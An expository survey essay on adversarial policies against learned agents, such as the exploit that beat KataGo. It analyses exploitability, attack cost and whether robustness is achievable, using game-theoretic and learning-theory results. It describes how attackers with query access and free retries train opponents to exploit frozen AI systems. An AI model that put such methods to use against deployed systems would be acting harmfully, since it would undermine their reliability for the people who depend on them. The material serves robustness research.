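# Adversarial policies against learned agents: is exploitability built in or fixable?

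## What an adversarial policy is, and four meanings of "structural"

An adversarial policy is a way of acting, learned by training against one particular AI system, that beats that system by exploiting its errors rather than by general skill. Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) gave the idea its present form in *Adversarial Policies*. They trained new opponents against simulated humanoid robots that had already learned simple contests, such as getting past a blocker or taking a penalty kick. In those two contests, the new opponents never learned to stand up. The sight of them lying on the ground in contorted positions made the robots play badly and lose. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) beat KataGo, a program that plays the board game Go far above human level, with an opponent that loses to amateurs.

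Researchers disagree about how much to infer from such results. In a March 2023 essay, *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems*, the research group FAR.AI wrote that many people in AI safety had assumed robustness would arrive by itself as systems grew more capable. FAR.AI argued that worst-case performance may instead keep lagging behind average performance, leaving even very advanced systems exploitable. Such a weakness could be called "structural", but the word can mean at least four things, and evidence for one is often not evidence for another. Distinguishing them requires a little game theory.

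### Policies, games and best responses

A policy is a rule that sets how likely an agent is to take each available action, for anything it might observe. A two-player game is zero-sum when one player's gain always equals the other's loss, as in chess, Go or two-player poker.

Rock-paper-scissors is the smallest useful case. *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Neller and Lanctot, 2013) uses it as a teaching example, with an opponent who plays rock 40% of the time, paper 30% and scissors 30%. A win scores 1, a loss −1 and a draw 0. Always playing paper beats rock and loses to scissors, so it earns an average of 0.4 − 0.3 = 0.1 points a round. Always playing rock earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0, and always playing scissors earns 0.3 − 0.4 = −0.1. Any mixture of the three earns a weighted average of those numbers, so no strategy does better than always playing paper. That makes it the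 best response, which is the strategy that does best against a given, fixed opponent.

When each player's policy is a best response to the other's, the pair forms a Nash equilibrium, and neither player can gain by changing policy alone. In rock-paper-scissors, this happens when both players choose each gesture a third of the time. Every strategy earns zero on average against a player who does that. Zero is the value of the game, meaning the average payoff a player can guarantee against any opponent.

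Exploitability measures how far a policy falls short of that guarantee. In the notation of Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, it is

exploitability(π) = v* − v(π, b(π))

where π is the policy, v* is the value of the game, b(π) is the best response to π, and v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against that best response. For the 40/30/30 player this comes to 0 − (−0.1) = 0.1. (Some authors add the figures for the two sides of the table and others average them, so numbers from different papers need checking before anyone compares them.)

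The 40/30/30 player's loss of a tenth of a point adds up because it recurs every round until the player changes strategy. At a dollar a round, a thousand rounds cost about a hundred dollars. The opponent doesn't need to know the percentages in advance. Someone who tried paper would find, after about 280 rounds, that the average gain was two standard errors above zero. The exploiter doesn't need to be a good player either. A player who always chooses paper loses a full point a round to anyone who chooses scissors, which makes the exploiter ten times as exploitable as the victim.

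Self-play can leave a trained system exploitable, like the 40/30/30 player. Programs like KataGo learn by playing many games against themselves, and training shifts them towards the moves that led to wins. Wang and colleagues note that idealised versions of self-play provably converge to a Nash equilibrium, at which a player cannot be exploited. The versions people actually run carry no such guarantee, because self-play penalises a mistake only when the opposing copy happens to exploit it, and that copy has the same blind spots as the system being trained.

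### Telling an exploit from a stronger player

Wang and colleagues rule out the possibility that their adversary beats a champion program simply by being better at the game. They look for non-transitivity, a cycle of results in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. Their adversary beats the victim, the victim beats an ordinary baseline player, and the baseline player beats the adversary. A generally stronger player would beat the baseline too. Rock-paper-scissors can produce the same cycle: always-paper beats the 40/30/30 player, who beats always-scissors, which beats always-paper. Wang and colleagues also record how much computation the attacker uses in training and in play, because otherwise training a program for longer could count as an "attack" on the original version. They say that if they had found a more efficient way to produce a stronger Go player, they would hesitate to call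 it an attack.

Real games contain enormous numbers of cycles. Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, prove that Go contains one with at least 2^1000 strategies. Their construction requires that each player can send the other *n* bits through moves alone while either player can still win. There are then 2^*n* strategies that each send their own number, read the opponent's, and play to the result assigned to that pair in a table drawn up beforehand. If the table has each strategy beat the next and the last beat the first, the strategies form a cycle. In Go, half the board is enough to send a thousand bits.

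Nobody plays like that, and such strategies are weak. Czarnecki and colleagues conjecture that cycles are common at intermediate levels of skill and disappear near the top. *Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (2021) found that pattern in rated games from the online server Lichess. But a sample of ordinary players contains hardly anyone who has trained solely to beat one particular opponent, so non-transitivity can be rare among observed players and still be available to an attacker who searches for it. This is how a Go program that beats professionals came to lose to an adversary that amateurs beat.

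Adversarial policies also differ from the better-known attacks on image classifiers in that they stay within the rules and affect the victim's observations only by acting. The attacks on classifiers edit the input directly, altering pixels too slightly for a person to notice but enough to change the classifier's answer. Gleave and colleagues point out that someone facing a system in the world usually cannot edit what it sees. A pedestrian can step into the road but cannot add noise to a car's camera image, and a trader can place orders but cannot rewrite the record of other people's orders.

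The restriction to zero-sum games also matters, because in a cooperative task any partner can ruin the result by not helping, which reveals nothing about the victim. *Robust and Diverse Multi-Agent Learning via Rational Policy Gradient* (2025) therefore describes a search for attackers that do more than sabotage. In a cooperative cooking game, one fixed policy scored 240 when paired with itself but 4.6 with an attacker that exploited its reliance on partners passing each other clockwise. This is a real flaw in the victim, but distinguishing it from mere obstruction required extra methods. Attacks on a language model's safeguards are an intermediate case. The attacker and defender have opposite goals, but the contest has no agreed value from which to subtract, so researchers report success rates rather than exploitability in the strict sense.

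### Why a trained attacker gives only a lower bound

Finding the exact best response requires searching the whole tree of possible play. Nobody can do this for Go, which has around 10^170 decision points by the count that Timbers and colleagues cite. Researchers can instead train an attacker and measure how much it wins. The best response wins at least as much as any trained attacker, so the attacker's winnings are only a lower bound on the victim's exploitability.

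A learned attacker can fall well short of the best possible exploit even against a very simple victim. Timbers and colleagues tested theirs on poker players so simple that the most an attacker could win is known exactly. Against one who always calls, the attacker won 1.61 big blinds a game (the big blind is a standard forced bet), or 69% of the 2.33 a perfect exploiter would have won. An older method built on hand-written poker rules got 99%. Against a player who acts at random, the learned attacker got about 99% and the hand-written one 65%. How much an attacker finds depends on how well its methods suit the victim's particular flaw. A successful attack therefore proves that a weakness exists, but an attack may fail only because its method was a poor fit.

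Exploitability also doesn't measure how hard a winning strategy is to find, and much of the later argument depends on this limitation. Timbers and colleagues observe that a strong chess program that loses to one very clever line of play has the same exploitability as a program that resigns on the first move, since each loses every game to its best response. The first program is clearly better, and they propose measuring the difference by the amount of training an attacker needs to find a winning line.

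### What the attacker is allowed to do

Nearly all the experiments grant the attacker three things.

The victim is a frozen policy, meaning its weights do not change while opponents study it. Gleave and colleagues defend this assumption by noting that developers of safety-critical systems normally validate a model and then freeze it, so that retraining cannot introduce new faults. In an ordinary two-player game, the opponent may change as fast as you do, but a frozen victim is effectively part of the attacker's environment. Because the victim chooses its actions by a fixed rule, the next state of the game depends only on the current state, the attacker's action and chance. The attacker therefore faces a one-player learning problem, which standard training methods can handle directly.

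The attacker also has gray-box access, which means it can run the victim on any input but can't see its weights. Wang and colleagues note that anyone who can run a copy of the system has this access, as with open-source or commercially sold Go programs. Gleave and colleagues gave their attackers slightly less access, showing them only the actions the victim chose, and called this black-box access.

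The attacker can also retry without limit, because losing uses only computing time. The robot attackers played for 20 million time steps and lost many times along the way.

Many real systems fail to meet at least one of these conditions. For example, a bank can close an account after a few odd transactions, and some systems keep learning while in use. Applying a result obtained under all three conditions to such a system therefore requires further argument.

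### Four claims

With this vocabulary, "the weakness is structural" splits into the following claims.

- Existence claim: some opponent can exploit any learned system of limited capacity.
- Cheapness claim: an attacker can find such an opponent for a small part of what the victim cost to train.
- Persistence claim: after each repair, an attacker can again find a new exploit cheaply.
- Deployment claim: the weakness comes from the conditions of use, in which a frozen policy meets opponents who can query it and retry.

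The existence claim is the easiest to believe. Wang and colleagues more or less assume it for Go, where perfect play is computationally out of reach and any victim must therefore have weak spots. The claim has to be limited to games too large for the system to solve, because in a game like rock-paper-scissors, choosing each gesture at random a third of the time takes almost no capacity and leaves nothing to exploit. A proof that no policy within a given budget of computation reaches zero exploitability in some broad class of games would support the claim. A system of modest size that had learned a very large game, with an exactly measured exploitability of practically nothing, would count against it. Even if true, the claim is weaker than it sounds, because an exploitability of a thousandth of a point would satisfy it, as would a flaw that no one could find in a century. Wang and colleagues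 expected the weak spots to be hard to find, because self-play should already have removed the easy ones.

*Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng, McLean and colleagues, 2024) provides a measure for testing the claim that adversaries take little computation to train. This is the least computation needed to train an adversary that wins a given share of games against the victim while using no more computation per move than the victim. Dividing it by the computation used to train the victim gives a ratio. For an adversary that wins half its games, the ratio cannot exceed one, because an attacker could always retrain the victim from scratch and win half the games against the original. A small ratio supports the claim, while ratios close to one, after serious attempts with several methods, would be evidence against it.

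A successful attack puts only an upper limit on the minimum cost of exploiting a victim, and the true minimum may be much lower. One cheap success is enough to show that a victim can be exploited cheaply, but an expensive success is little evidence of the opposite. Optimists therefore have the harder job, because they must argue from failures to find a cheaper attack. However, a small ratio of attack cost to training cost can make a victim seem more vulnerable than it is, since 5% of an enormous training budget is still more than most attackers have.

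The main disagreement between people who speak of a "fixable bug" and people who speak of a "structural flaw" is over the persistence claim. Testing it requires an adaptive attacker, one who designs or retrains the attack after seeing the defence. Replaying old attacks against a repaired system is not enough. *Profit is the Red Team* (2026), for example, reports that profit-seeking opponents found ways to exploit AI agents in simple economic games, and that many of those attacks failed once the agents' instructions included rules drawn from them. That result covers attacks already found, so it doesn't show whether new ones would succeed. According to CSET's *Securing AI*, patches for machine-learning systems often close a hole only partly, with significant expense or loss of performance, which makes them worse than the usual software patch but not useless. If the attacker's costs stayed flat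 through a series of repairs, that would support persistence. If they rose with every repair until they exceeded the cost of training the victim, that would refute it for practical purposes, even if some exploit always remained.

The deployment claim is about the cause of exploitability, not its extent. Machine-learning theory usually treats the environment as fixed. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) argues that deployment breaks this assumption, because other people and programs watch the system and adapt. If the system stays frozen, only they are learning. The direct test is to keep the same weights and vary the conditions, for example by limiting queries or penalising failed attempts. If attacks then become much rarer or more difficult, that supports the claim. An exploit that worked on the first attempt against a system the attacker had never queried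 would count against it, as would one that kept winning against a system allowed to learn from its losses.

This last claim is compatible with the other three and leaves more room for hope. Raff, Benaroch and Farris argue that most real-world applications may not immediately need robust models, because other design choices can remove the risk. If they are right, a developer could field a system that nobody manages to exploit, even if the model has flaws that take little effort to find and repairs do not last.

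## Proofs about players with limited computation

For Go, mathematics comes close to settling the existence claim. In 1983 the computer scientist J. M. Robson proved that generalised Go is EXPTIME-complete. "Generalised" means that the board can have any size, n by n, and the problem is to decide who wins from a given position. EXPTIME is the class of problems that a computer can solve in time exponential in the length of the input, and a complete problem is as hard as any other in the class. Some problems in EXPTIME provably have no polynomial-time solution, so Go has none either. A program whose thinking time grows only polynomially with the board must therefore misjudge positions on arbitrarily large boards. (If it misjudged only finitely many, a programmer could patch it with a list of the right answers.)

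A program can misjudge who wins from a position without playing a losing move. Suppose a fast program always found a winning move when one existed. Anyone could then learn who wins from a position by letting the program play both sides to the end. But Robson assumed the basic ko rule, which forbids only the immediate recreation of the previous position, so a game can last exponentially many moves. Playing it out would need little memory but perhaps a great deal of time. The program's existence would therefore contradict only the belief that some EXPTIME problems need more than polynomial memory, which most complexity theorists hold but nobody has proved.

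Robson's theorem also covers every position, whereas a player only has to handle positions that an opponent can bring about, which can be much easier. For example, someone who plays chess against two masters at once, White on one board and Black on the other, can relay each master's moves to the other and be sure of scoring one point out of two. The player doesn't have to evaluate any positions, even though generalised chess is also EXPTIME-complete.

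Robson's theorem describes only how the difficulty of Go grows as the board gets larger, so it implies nothing about play on a 19 by 19 board. That board has a finite number of positions, so a big enough table of best moves would give perfect play instantly. Nobody could build such a table, so KataGo surely makes errors, but the theorem would still be true if finding one of them took longer than the age of the universe.

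### Finite automata in matching pennies

A theorem about how few resources an exploiter needs has to limit the exploiter's resources as well as the victim's. Game theorists began doing this in the 1980s with finite automata, which Abraham Neyman used in 1985 to explain how players could cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma repeated a fixed number of times. An automaton has a finite number of states, and that number is its size. Each state fixes the automaton's action, and the opponent's action then determines the next state. Neyman's *Cooperation, Repetition, and Automata* surveys what happens when automata of different sizes play the same game against each other repeatedly.

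In matching pennies, two players each show heads or tails. The exploiter wins a point from the victim if the coins match and loses a point if they don't. The value of the game is zero, and a player can secure it by choosing heads or tails with equal probability. But these automata can't randomize during play. Any randomness comes beforehand, when a player draws a machine from some distribution over machines.

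An exploiter who knows which machine the victim drew can win every round by running a copy of it and showing whatever the copy is about to show. This works even if the victim's machine reacts to the exploiter's moves, because the exploiter can feed those moves to the copy. The exploiter needs no more states than the victim has.

Keeping the draw secret changes the result. Let the victim have n states and the exploiter m(n). Write V(n, m(n)) for the victim's average payoff per round when both draw their machines optimally, and v for the value of a single round. In *Repeated Games with Finite Automata* (1993), Ben-Porath proved that for any two-player zero-sum game,

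if log m(n) / n → 0 as n → ∞, then lim inf V(n, m(n)) ≥ v.

The condition holds when m(n) is n², n^100, or any other function that grows more slowly than every exponential. Even with that size advantage, the exploiter gains nothing in the limit.

In Neyman's proof for matching pennies, the victim tosses a coin n times before play begins and then repeats that string of results forever, which takes n states. The exploiter has m states, and its state at the start of any stretch of n rounds holds everything it remembers from earlier rounds. From any given starting state, its guesses about a random string are no better than chance, so the probability that it wins more than ε a round on average is at most e^(−ε²n/2). Summing over the states, the probability that the string lets the exploiter do this well from any of them is at most m·e^(−ε²n/2), which is tiny unless m is exponential in n. With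 n = 10,000 and ε = 0.1, the bound for each state is about 2 × 10^−22, so an exploiter with 10^18 states has at most about one chance in 5,000 of winning by more than a tenth of a point a round.

Against an exponentially larger exploiter, the protection fails. Neyman shows that if m(n) is at least e^(Kn), with K greater than the natural logarithm of the number of actions available to the victim, the victim's payoff falls to what it could secure by announcing every move in advance. In matching pennies, that means losing practically every round. *Complexity and Effective Prediction* (Neyman and Spencer, 2008) puts the threshold for full prediction in this game at about 2^n states, though an exploiter with 1.999^n states already comes close. *Playing odds and evens with finite automata* (Makarov, 2020) proves that a single machine with 2^n states, times a polynomial factor, wins all but finitely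 many rounds against every n-state machine, and no machine with far fewer than 2^n states can do this.

So it is false that a player with more computation can always exploit one with less. The claim that exploitation takes little computation also fails as a general law, at least if computation is measured by machine size. Neyman proves that some n-state machines can avoid exploitation even by an opponent who knows them, provided that the opponent's size m is so small that m log m is negligible compared with n. The victim again repeats a long string, which is now fixed and public, but a much smaller machine can't store enough of the string to exploit it. A machine that exploits such a victim must be nearly as large as the victim, up to a logarithmic factor.

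This should not reassure anyone who deploys a real system, because counting states makes exploitation look harder than it is. A computer with b bits of memory has 2^b states, so the 10^18 states in the example take only 60 bits. An exploiter that recorded the victim's first 10,000 tosses, in little more than a kilobyte, would win every round from then on. Neyman and Spencer note that a big enough exploiter doesn't need exponentially many rounds either, as long as the number of rounds grows faster than n log n.

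Ben-Porath's victim is also safe only while its draw stays secret. With the same n states, it breaks even against an exploiter who doesn't know which machine was drawn and loses every round to one who does. A frozen policy that anyone can query has no such secrecy, and an attacker with gray-box access is in nearly the same position as the exploiter who knows the machine. This gives some support to the deployment claim, since only the exploiter's knowledge differs between the two results.

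An exploiter who knows the opponent's machine still has to work out the best response. *Non-computable strategies and discounted repeated games*, by Nachbar and Zame, points out that every automaton has a best response that some automaton can play, but there may be no automaton that can find it. A Turing machine, the standard model of a general-purpose computer, can always find it. This leaves open how long the search would take, which is what matters for the claim that exploitation takes little computation.

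### Players who learn to predict each other

The automata results concern fixed machines, but another body of theory lets both sides learn. In the standard model, each player has a belief, a probability distribution over the opponent's strategies for the whole repeated game. The player updates it by Bayes's rule and plays a best response to it. Kalai and Lehrer proved in 1993 that if each player's belief gives some weight to what the other actually does, play comes to resemble a Nash equilibrium. It is unclear why the players would have such beliefs unless they had more or less agreed on an equilibrium beforehand.

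*Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) showed that this is a serious obstacle. In its matching-pennies example, each player expects the other to use one of three strategies: always heads, always tails, or a fresh coin toss every round. Either player could learn to predict any of the three. But the best response to such a belief is to watch the opponent and exploit any pattern, and none of the three strategies does that. By optimising, each player does something the other was certain would not happen. Adding cleverer strategies to the list doesn't help, because the best response to the longer list is cleverer still.

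In Nachbar (2003), in *Beliefs in Repeated Games*, the general theorem takes the form of a clash between three conditions on the set of strategies that the players consider possible:

- Learnability: each player would come to predict any strategy in the set.
- Consistency: the set contains a best response for each player.
- Diversity: the set is roughly symmetrical between the players and includes simple variants of its members, such as the same strategy with heads and tails swapped.

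For a large class of games, including matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, no beliefs satisfy all three conditions. The proof gives each strategy an "evil twin", an opposing strategy chosen so that any player who learned to predict it would want to switch to a different strategy. Diversity means that the twin is in the set, and learnability means that the player would come to predict it, so the original strategy can't have been a best response. The argument also covers players who randomise and players who optimise only approximately.

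This result is about failing to optimise, which does not by itself make a learner exploitable. Someone who tosses a fair coin in every round of matching pennies does not exploit a predictable opponent, but no opponent can beat them on average. Nachbar draws this distinction himself. He adds that he has shown only that the assumptions do not rule out failure to reach equilibrium, not that such failure is likely.

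One step in his reasoning bears on adversarial policies. For any rule that forecasts the opponent's next move from the history of play, there is an opponent that does the opposite of whatever the rule forecasts as more likely. Against that opponent, the forecast probability is wrong by at least one half in every round. So no forecaster can be right about every opponent, however much it has learned. These errors lose it points only if it acts on its forecasts in a way that the opponent can anticipate.

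Later work avoids the theorem by dropping one of its conditions. Norman (2022), in *The Possibility of Bayesian Learning in Repeated Games*, requires players to learn to predict only opponents who are themselves optimising. In many coordination games, an evil twin hurts itself as well as its victim, so a player can reasonably ignore the possibility of meeting one, and learning succeeds. In matching pennies the obstacle remains, because a player does best by hurting the other. The same is true of the contests where adversarial policies operate, so Norman's approach does not avoid the theorem there.

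Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, avoid Nachbar's theorem even in matching pennies. Nachbar assumed that for every randomised strategy in the set of strategies, the set also contains a deterministic one that takes only actions the randomised strategy might take. Wyeth and colleagues build a set without this property using a reflective oracle, a hypothetical device that answers questions about what programs will do, including programs that consult the oracle. It answers at random where any definite answer would contradict itself. Bayesian players whose beliefs range over this set converge to approximate equilibrium.

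Nobody could deploy such a player as it stands. The strategies are limit-computable, which means that a program can approximate them ever more closely but has no way to compute how close it has come, and every player has to share the same oracle. Still, the construction shows that it is logically possible for mutually adapting learners to reach equilibrium. Economists have also found fairly simple learning rules that lead to equilibrium in every finite game, by dropping the requirement that players best-respond to a belief.

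### Copying players who are already in equilibrium

If equilibrium is hard to learn from scratch, a system might copy it from experts. Bergerault, Cevher and Mehr (2026), in *Matching Multiple Experts*, study how exploitable the copy is. For a single learner in a fixed environment, a small copying error leads to a correspondingly bounded loss. In a game with opponents, an imitator can be exploitable even if it matches the experts exactly in every situation they reached, because an opponent can take it into situations the demonstrations don't cover. The paper adapts a construction in which such an imitator's exploitability grows in proportion to the effective length of the game.

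They also prove that it is PPAD-hard to compute the smallest exploitability an imitator could have, given the game and the amount of imitation error. This makes the problem at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium in an arbitrary two-player game, for which nobody knows a polynomial-time method. A developer who has measured the imitation error therefore can't expect an efficient general procedure for computing even the best-case exploitability.

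This is a limit on what developers can compute about exploitability, and it doesn't show that imitators are exploitable. The proof relies on the difficulty of finding equilibria in arbitrary two-player games, so it doesn't establish the same limit for zero-sum games in particular. Linear programming solves a two-player zero-sum game in time polynomial in the size of its payoff table, though in Go that table is astronomically large. In *SUB-PLAY*, Ma, Dai and colleagues (2024) infer that deployed policies are exploitable because finding an equilibrium in a contest among many agents is at least as hard as PPAD. That inference is too quick, because even when the worst case is hard, many particular games may be easy, and a policy may miss equilibrium by a negligible amount.

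Bergerault and colleagues can bound the imitators' exploitability in one special case, where each expert's strategy is the best available whatever the other players do. The exploitability is then at most 2nε/(1 − γ)², where n is the number of players, ε is the copying error, and γ is the discount factor, which multiplies a reward's weight for each step of delay. With two players, an error of 0.001 and a discount factor of 0.9, the bound is 0.4, compared with a worst possible exploitability of 20. Matching pennies has no such strategy, since the best move always depends on what the opponent does.

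### What self-play guarantees

Self-play doesn't depend on demonstrations, and an idealised form of it has been proved to converge. In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly plays a best response to the average of the opponent's past play. Julia Robinson proved the same year that in two-player zero-sum games the players' average strategies converge to a Nash equilibrium.

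The averaging is essential. Suppose that each new version of a rock-paper-scissors program learns only to beat the version before it. The versions cycle from rock to paper to scissors and back to rock. Each loses every round to its successor, so the latest version is as exploitable after a million rounds of training as it was after the first. A player who chose at random among three successive versions each round would be playing the equilibrium strategy. In fictitious play, too, the newest best response is normally a single gesture that anyone could beat, and Robinson's theorem applies only to the average.

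Practical training breaks nearly every condition of the proof. Developers usually deploy a recent network rather than an average over the whole training history, although some train against a pool of older versions, which recovers part of the averaging. The theorem assumes an exact best response, but each training update is only a small step towards a better one. Training also stops after finitely many games. A best response must be right in every situation the opponent could create, but a network learns mainly from positions that arise in its own games, so errors that both players share can go uncorrected.

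Ma and colleagues call this missing guarantee the fundamental reason that adversarial policies exist. It is certainly part of the explanation, but the lack of a proof only removes one reason to expect zero exploitability. We can't infer from it how much exploitability to expect or how hard it would be to find. The theorem also applies only to zero-sum games. In some other games, as Nachbar recounts, fictitious play falls into cycles that are obvious to an observer but that the players never detect. Regret bounds provide a different kind of guarantee, but only for players who keep learning.

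### Whether cycles disappear as players improve

Czarnecki and colleagues give a reason to think that practical self-play might work anyway. If cycles become rarer as players get stronger, as they conjecture, a program that keeps beating its predecessors should eventually get past the cycles, and only a generally strong player could then beat it.

To look for this pattern, they take a table of results between many sampled strategies and find its Nash equilibrium. The strategies the equilibrium uses form the top cluster. They remove these, find the equilibrium of the rest, and repeat until no strategies are left. In a range of games, the clusters were small at the top and bottom and large in the middle, like a spinning top. The intuition is that there are many ways to play at a middling level but few ways to play very well or to lose to everyone.

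They also prove that if a pool of opponents contains every member of some cluster, any new strategy that beats the whole pool must come from a higher cluster. If it came from the same cluster or a lower one, it would have been available when that cluster's equilibrium was computed, and no available strategy beats an equilibrium. So a sufficiently varied pool keeps training from going in circles, and near the top, where clusters are small, the pool needn't be large.

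How well this protects a deployed system depends on what "the top" means. If it means low exploitability, the claim is provable and nearly trivial, because a policy with almost no exploitability by definition cannot do much worse than the value of the game against any opponent. If it means a high rating, the claim is only a conjecture, supported by samples that include few dedicated exploiters. Self-play produces high ratings, but KataGo's defeats show that a highly rated policy can still be highly exploitable. On the spinning-top picture, that would put KataGo in the wide middle.

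## Proofs about the cost of learning a robust model

The spinning-top picture doesn't explain why a strong program would still be exploitable. The program may have too few parameters to play robustly, or its developers may lack the data or computing time to train it to do so. Theorists have studied all three causes, but mostly for models that turn one input into one output, with attackers who can change that input only slightly. Their results need some adaptation before they apply to games.

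### Too few parameters

Bubeck and Sellke measure fragility by the Lipschitz constant, which is the largest change in a model's output per unit of change in its input. A high constant means that somewhere a small change of input alters the output a lot. Their law of robustness, which they proved in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry* (2021), concerns a model with p parameters that learns from n examples, each consisting of d numbers and a noisy label. If the model's average squared error on those examples is below the noise level, then with high probability its Lipschitz constant is at least of order

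(ε/σ) · √(nd/p)

where σ² is the variance of the noise, ε is how far the error falls below it, and logarithmic factors are left out.

Suppose there are a million examples in a thousand dimensions, and ignore the factor ε/σ, which is at most one. About a million parameters are enough to fit the labels, since solving n equations generally takes n unknowns. But with that many parameters, the bound on the slope is √(10^9/10^6), or about 32. The examples typically lie at least a distance of 1 apart and the labels run from −1 to 1, so at a slope of 32 the output could go from one extreme to the other within a sixteenth of that distance. The bound falls to about 3 with a hundred million parameters, and to 1 with nd parameters, which is a billion.

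The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes any smooth function take nearly the same value on almost all inputs. A fixed function with Lipschitz constant L therefore fits all n random labels with probability at most about e^(−nd/L²). A family with p parameters contains roughly e^p noticeably different functions, so the probability that any of them fits is at most about e^(p − nd/L²). This is negligible unless L² is at least about nd/p.

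The bound is essentially the best possible. A model can store every example and its label, which takes n(d + 1) numbers, and place a smooth bump of the right height around each example. It then fits the data with a Lipschitz constant that doesn't grow with n or d.

The law also assumes that the weights are not extremely large. Bubeck and Sellke show that it fails for three-layer networks without that assumption, but *A law of robustness for two-layer neural networks with arbitrary weights* (2026) proves that it still holds for two-layer networks with piecewise-linear units. The assumption of isoperimetry matters more. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) proves a bound without it, but according to Peter's survey of later work, *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026), that bound is only of order √(n/p) for arbitrary bounded data. With a million examples and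 a million parameters, √(n/p) is 1, so the bound doesn't force the model to be fragile.

A developer can also avoid the law's constraint by not fitting the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training once the error reaches the noise level, and they cite experiments in which this helped. A Go network learns from the results of its own games, which are noisy because both sides make mistakes, but it doesn't have to memorise those results.

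Of the four claims, the law mainly supports the claim that a weakness exists, which it derives from limited capacity. It gives little support to the claim that the weakness is easy to find, because the Lipschitz constant depends only on where the model is steepest. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit noisy data while its average squared slope is exponentially small, so an attacker might have to search for a long time. *The Price of Robustness* (von Berg, Fono and colleagues, 2026) partly closes this gap for classifiers. It puts an upper bound on the average distance from an input to the nearest one that the model labels differently. For a classifier that fits noisy labels with about n parameters, the bound is of order 1/√d, or about 0.03 in a thousand dimensions, so a typical input is close to one that gets a different label.

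Having enough parameters doesn't guarantee robustness either. Peter cites a simple kind of model that stays fragile at every size, and says it is an open problem whether any training algorithm reaches the smoothness that the law permits. In 2021 Bubeck and Sellke speculated that robust models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, might need 10 to 100 billion parameters. Networks trained for robustness on ImageNet had at most about a billion at the time. Experiments are needed to find out whether larger models are harder to attack in practice.

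The law is hard to apply to Go. A single stone can decide whether a large group lives, so the correct evaluation of positions is far from smooth, and a high Lipschitz constant doesn't indicate error. An opponent can reach positions only through legal moves, but some of these positions may be unlike anything in the training games, and even a very smooth model can be wrong there. Peter extends the law to examples that arrive in a chain, each depending on the one before, and gets the same rate. But the proof assumes that the chain's statistics stay constant and that each label depends only on the current state. An adaptive opponent violates the first assumption by changing what the model encounters in response to the model's behavior.

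### Too little data or computing time

*Adversarial Examples from Computational Constraints* (Bubeck, Lee and colleagues, 2019) lists four possible reasons why known classifiers are fragile: no robust classifier exists, finding one takes too much data, finding one takes too much computation, or nobody has discovered the right algorithm.

These proofs count against the explanation that models are exploitable because they have too little training data. If a robust classifier exists, a learner can try every candidate and keep the one that makes the fewest errors on its examples under the worst allowed perturbations. The number of examples this takes grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, which is 1,000 (in base 2) for 2^1000 candidates. Robustness can still require more data than accuracy does. In a construction by Schmidt and colleagues, one example is enough to learn to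 separate two clouds of points in d dimensions, but separating them robustly takes on the order of √d examples, or about 32 when d is 1,000.

Nobody can try 2^1000 candidates, though, so computation may be the obstacle even when there is enough data. The simplest proof is in *Adversarial Examples from Cryptographic Pseudo-Random Generators* (2018), by the same four researchers. The task is to distinguish random strings of bits from the output of a pseudo-random generator, a program that stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. The generator can produce only a tiny fraction of all strings, so a random string almost always differs from each of them in many places. A classifier can therefore remain accurate despite large changes to its input. The researchers choose a generator with a secret key, a pair of large prime numbers, that makes classification efficient for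 anyone who knows it. A learner given only examples does no better than chance in any feasible time, unless a standard cryptographic assumption is false.

They then attach to each string an extra number that reveals the label. Ordinary learning becomes trivial, because the classifier can read the label from that number. But an attacker can shift the number slightly so that it is the same for both classes. The classifier must then rely on the string alone, and its accuracy falls to chance.

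The 2019 paper also proves a result that needs no cryptographic assumption. It covers algorithms that learn only from averages over the data, not individual examples, including the gradient descent used to train neural networks. In the task constructed for the proof, a linear classifier is accurate and a moderate number of examples is enough to identify a robust classifier, but any algorithm of this kind needs exponentially many queries for such averages to find it.

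In the cryptographic task, attacks exist against every learner with feasible computing time. They require no search, and they persist after retraining because the new classifier still lacks the key. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2019) point out in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?* that earlier impossibility results proved only that damaging changes exist, which leaves open whether an attacker can compute them. But Bubeck and colleagues designed their tasks to be hard, so the proofs show only that computational limits could be what makes real classifiers fragile.

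These proofs also have little bearing on board games. The learner in the cryptographic task fails because the examples conceal a key, whereas a Go program has all the rules, can generate as many positions as it needs, and can search ahead from each. If robust Go is hard to learn, that must be because the game itself is hard, as Robson's theorem suggests for large boards. The attacker in the cryptographic task changes one number in one input, which is much simpler than steering a game over a hundred moves against a player who responds.

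### Watermarks, defences and transferable attacks

*The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) proves that for every classification task that a learner with a given amount of computation can learn, at least one of the following exists:

- Watermark: someone can train an accurate model along with secret test inputs that look ordinary but that a recipient of the model will often get wrong. Someone with enough computation to train a model from scratch could answer them correctly, so the errors are evidence of copying.
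- Adversarial defence: a defender can train an accurate model with an alarm that rarely goes off on ordinary data. Any batch of inputs from an attacker either gets mostly correct answers or sets off the alarm.
- Transferable attack: an attacker can produce inputs that look ordinary but fool every model that a defender with the same computation could train.

The proof sets up a zero-sum game between a watermarker and a recipient who tries to answer the watermarker's secret inputs correctly or detect them. Each player chooses among the finitely many programs up to a certain size, so the game has an equilibrium. If the equilibrium favours the recipient, the recipient's strategy can be used as a defence. It runs on incoming inputs and raises an alarm if it detects an attack or disagrees with the model too often. If the equilibrium favours the watermarker, recipients can neither answer the secret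 inputs correctly nor detect them, even though they hold the model. Those inputs are a watermark if someone who trains from scratch can answer them, and a transferable attack if nobody with the same amount of computation can.

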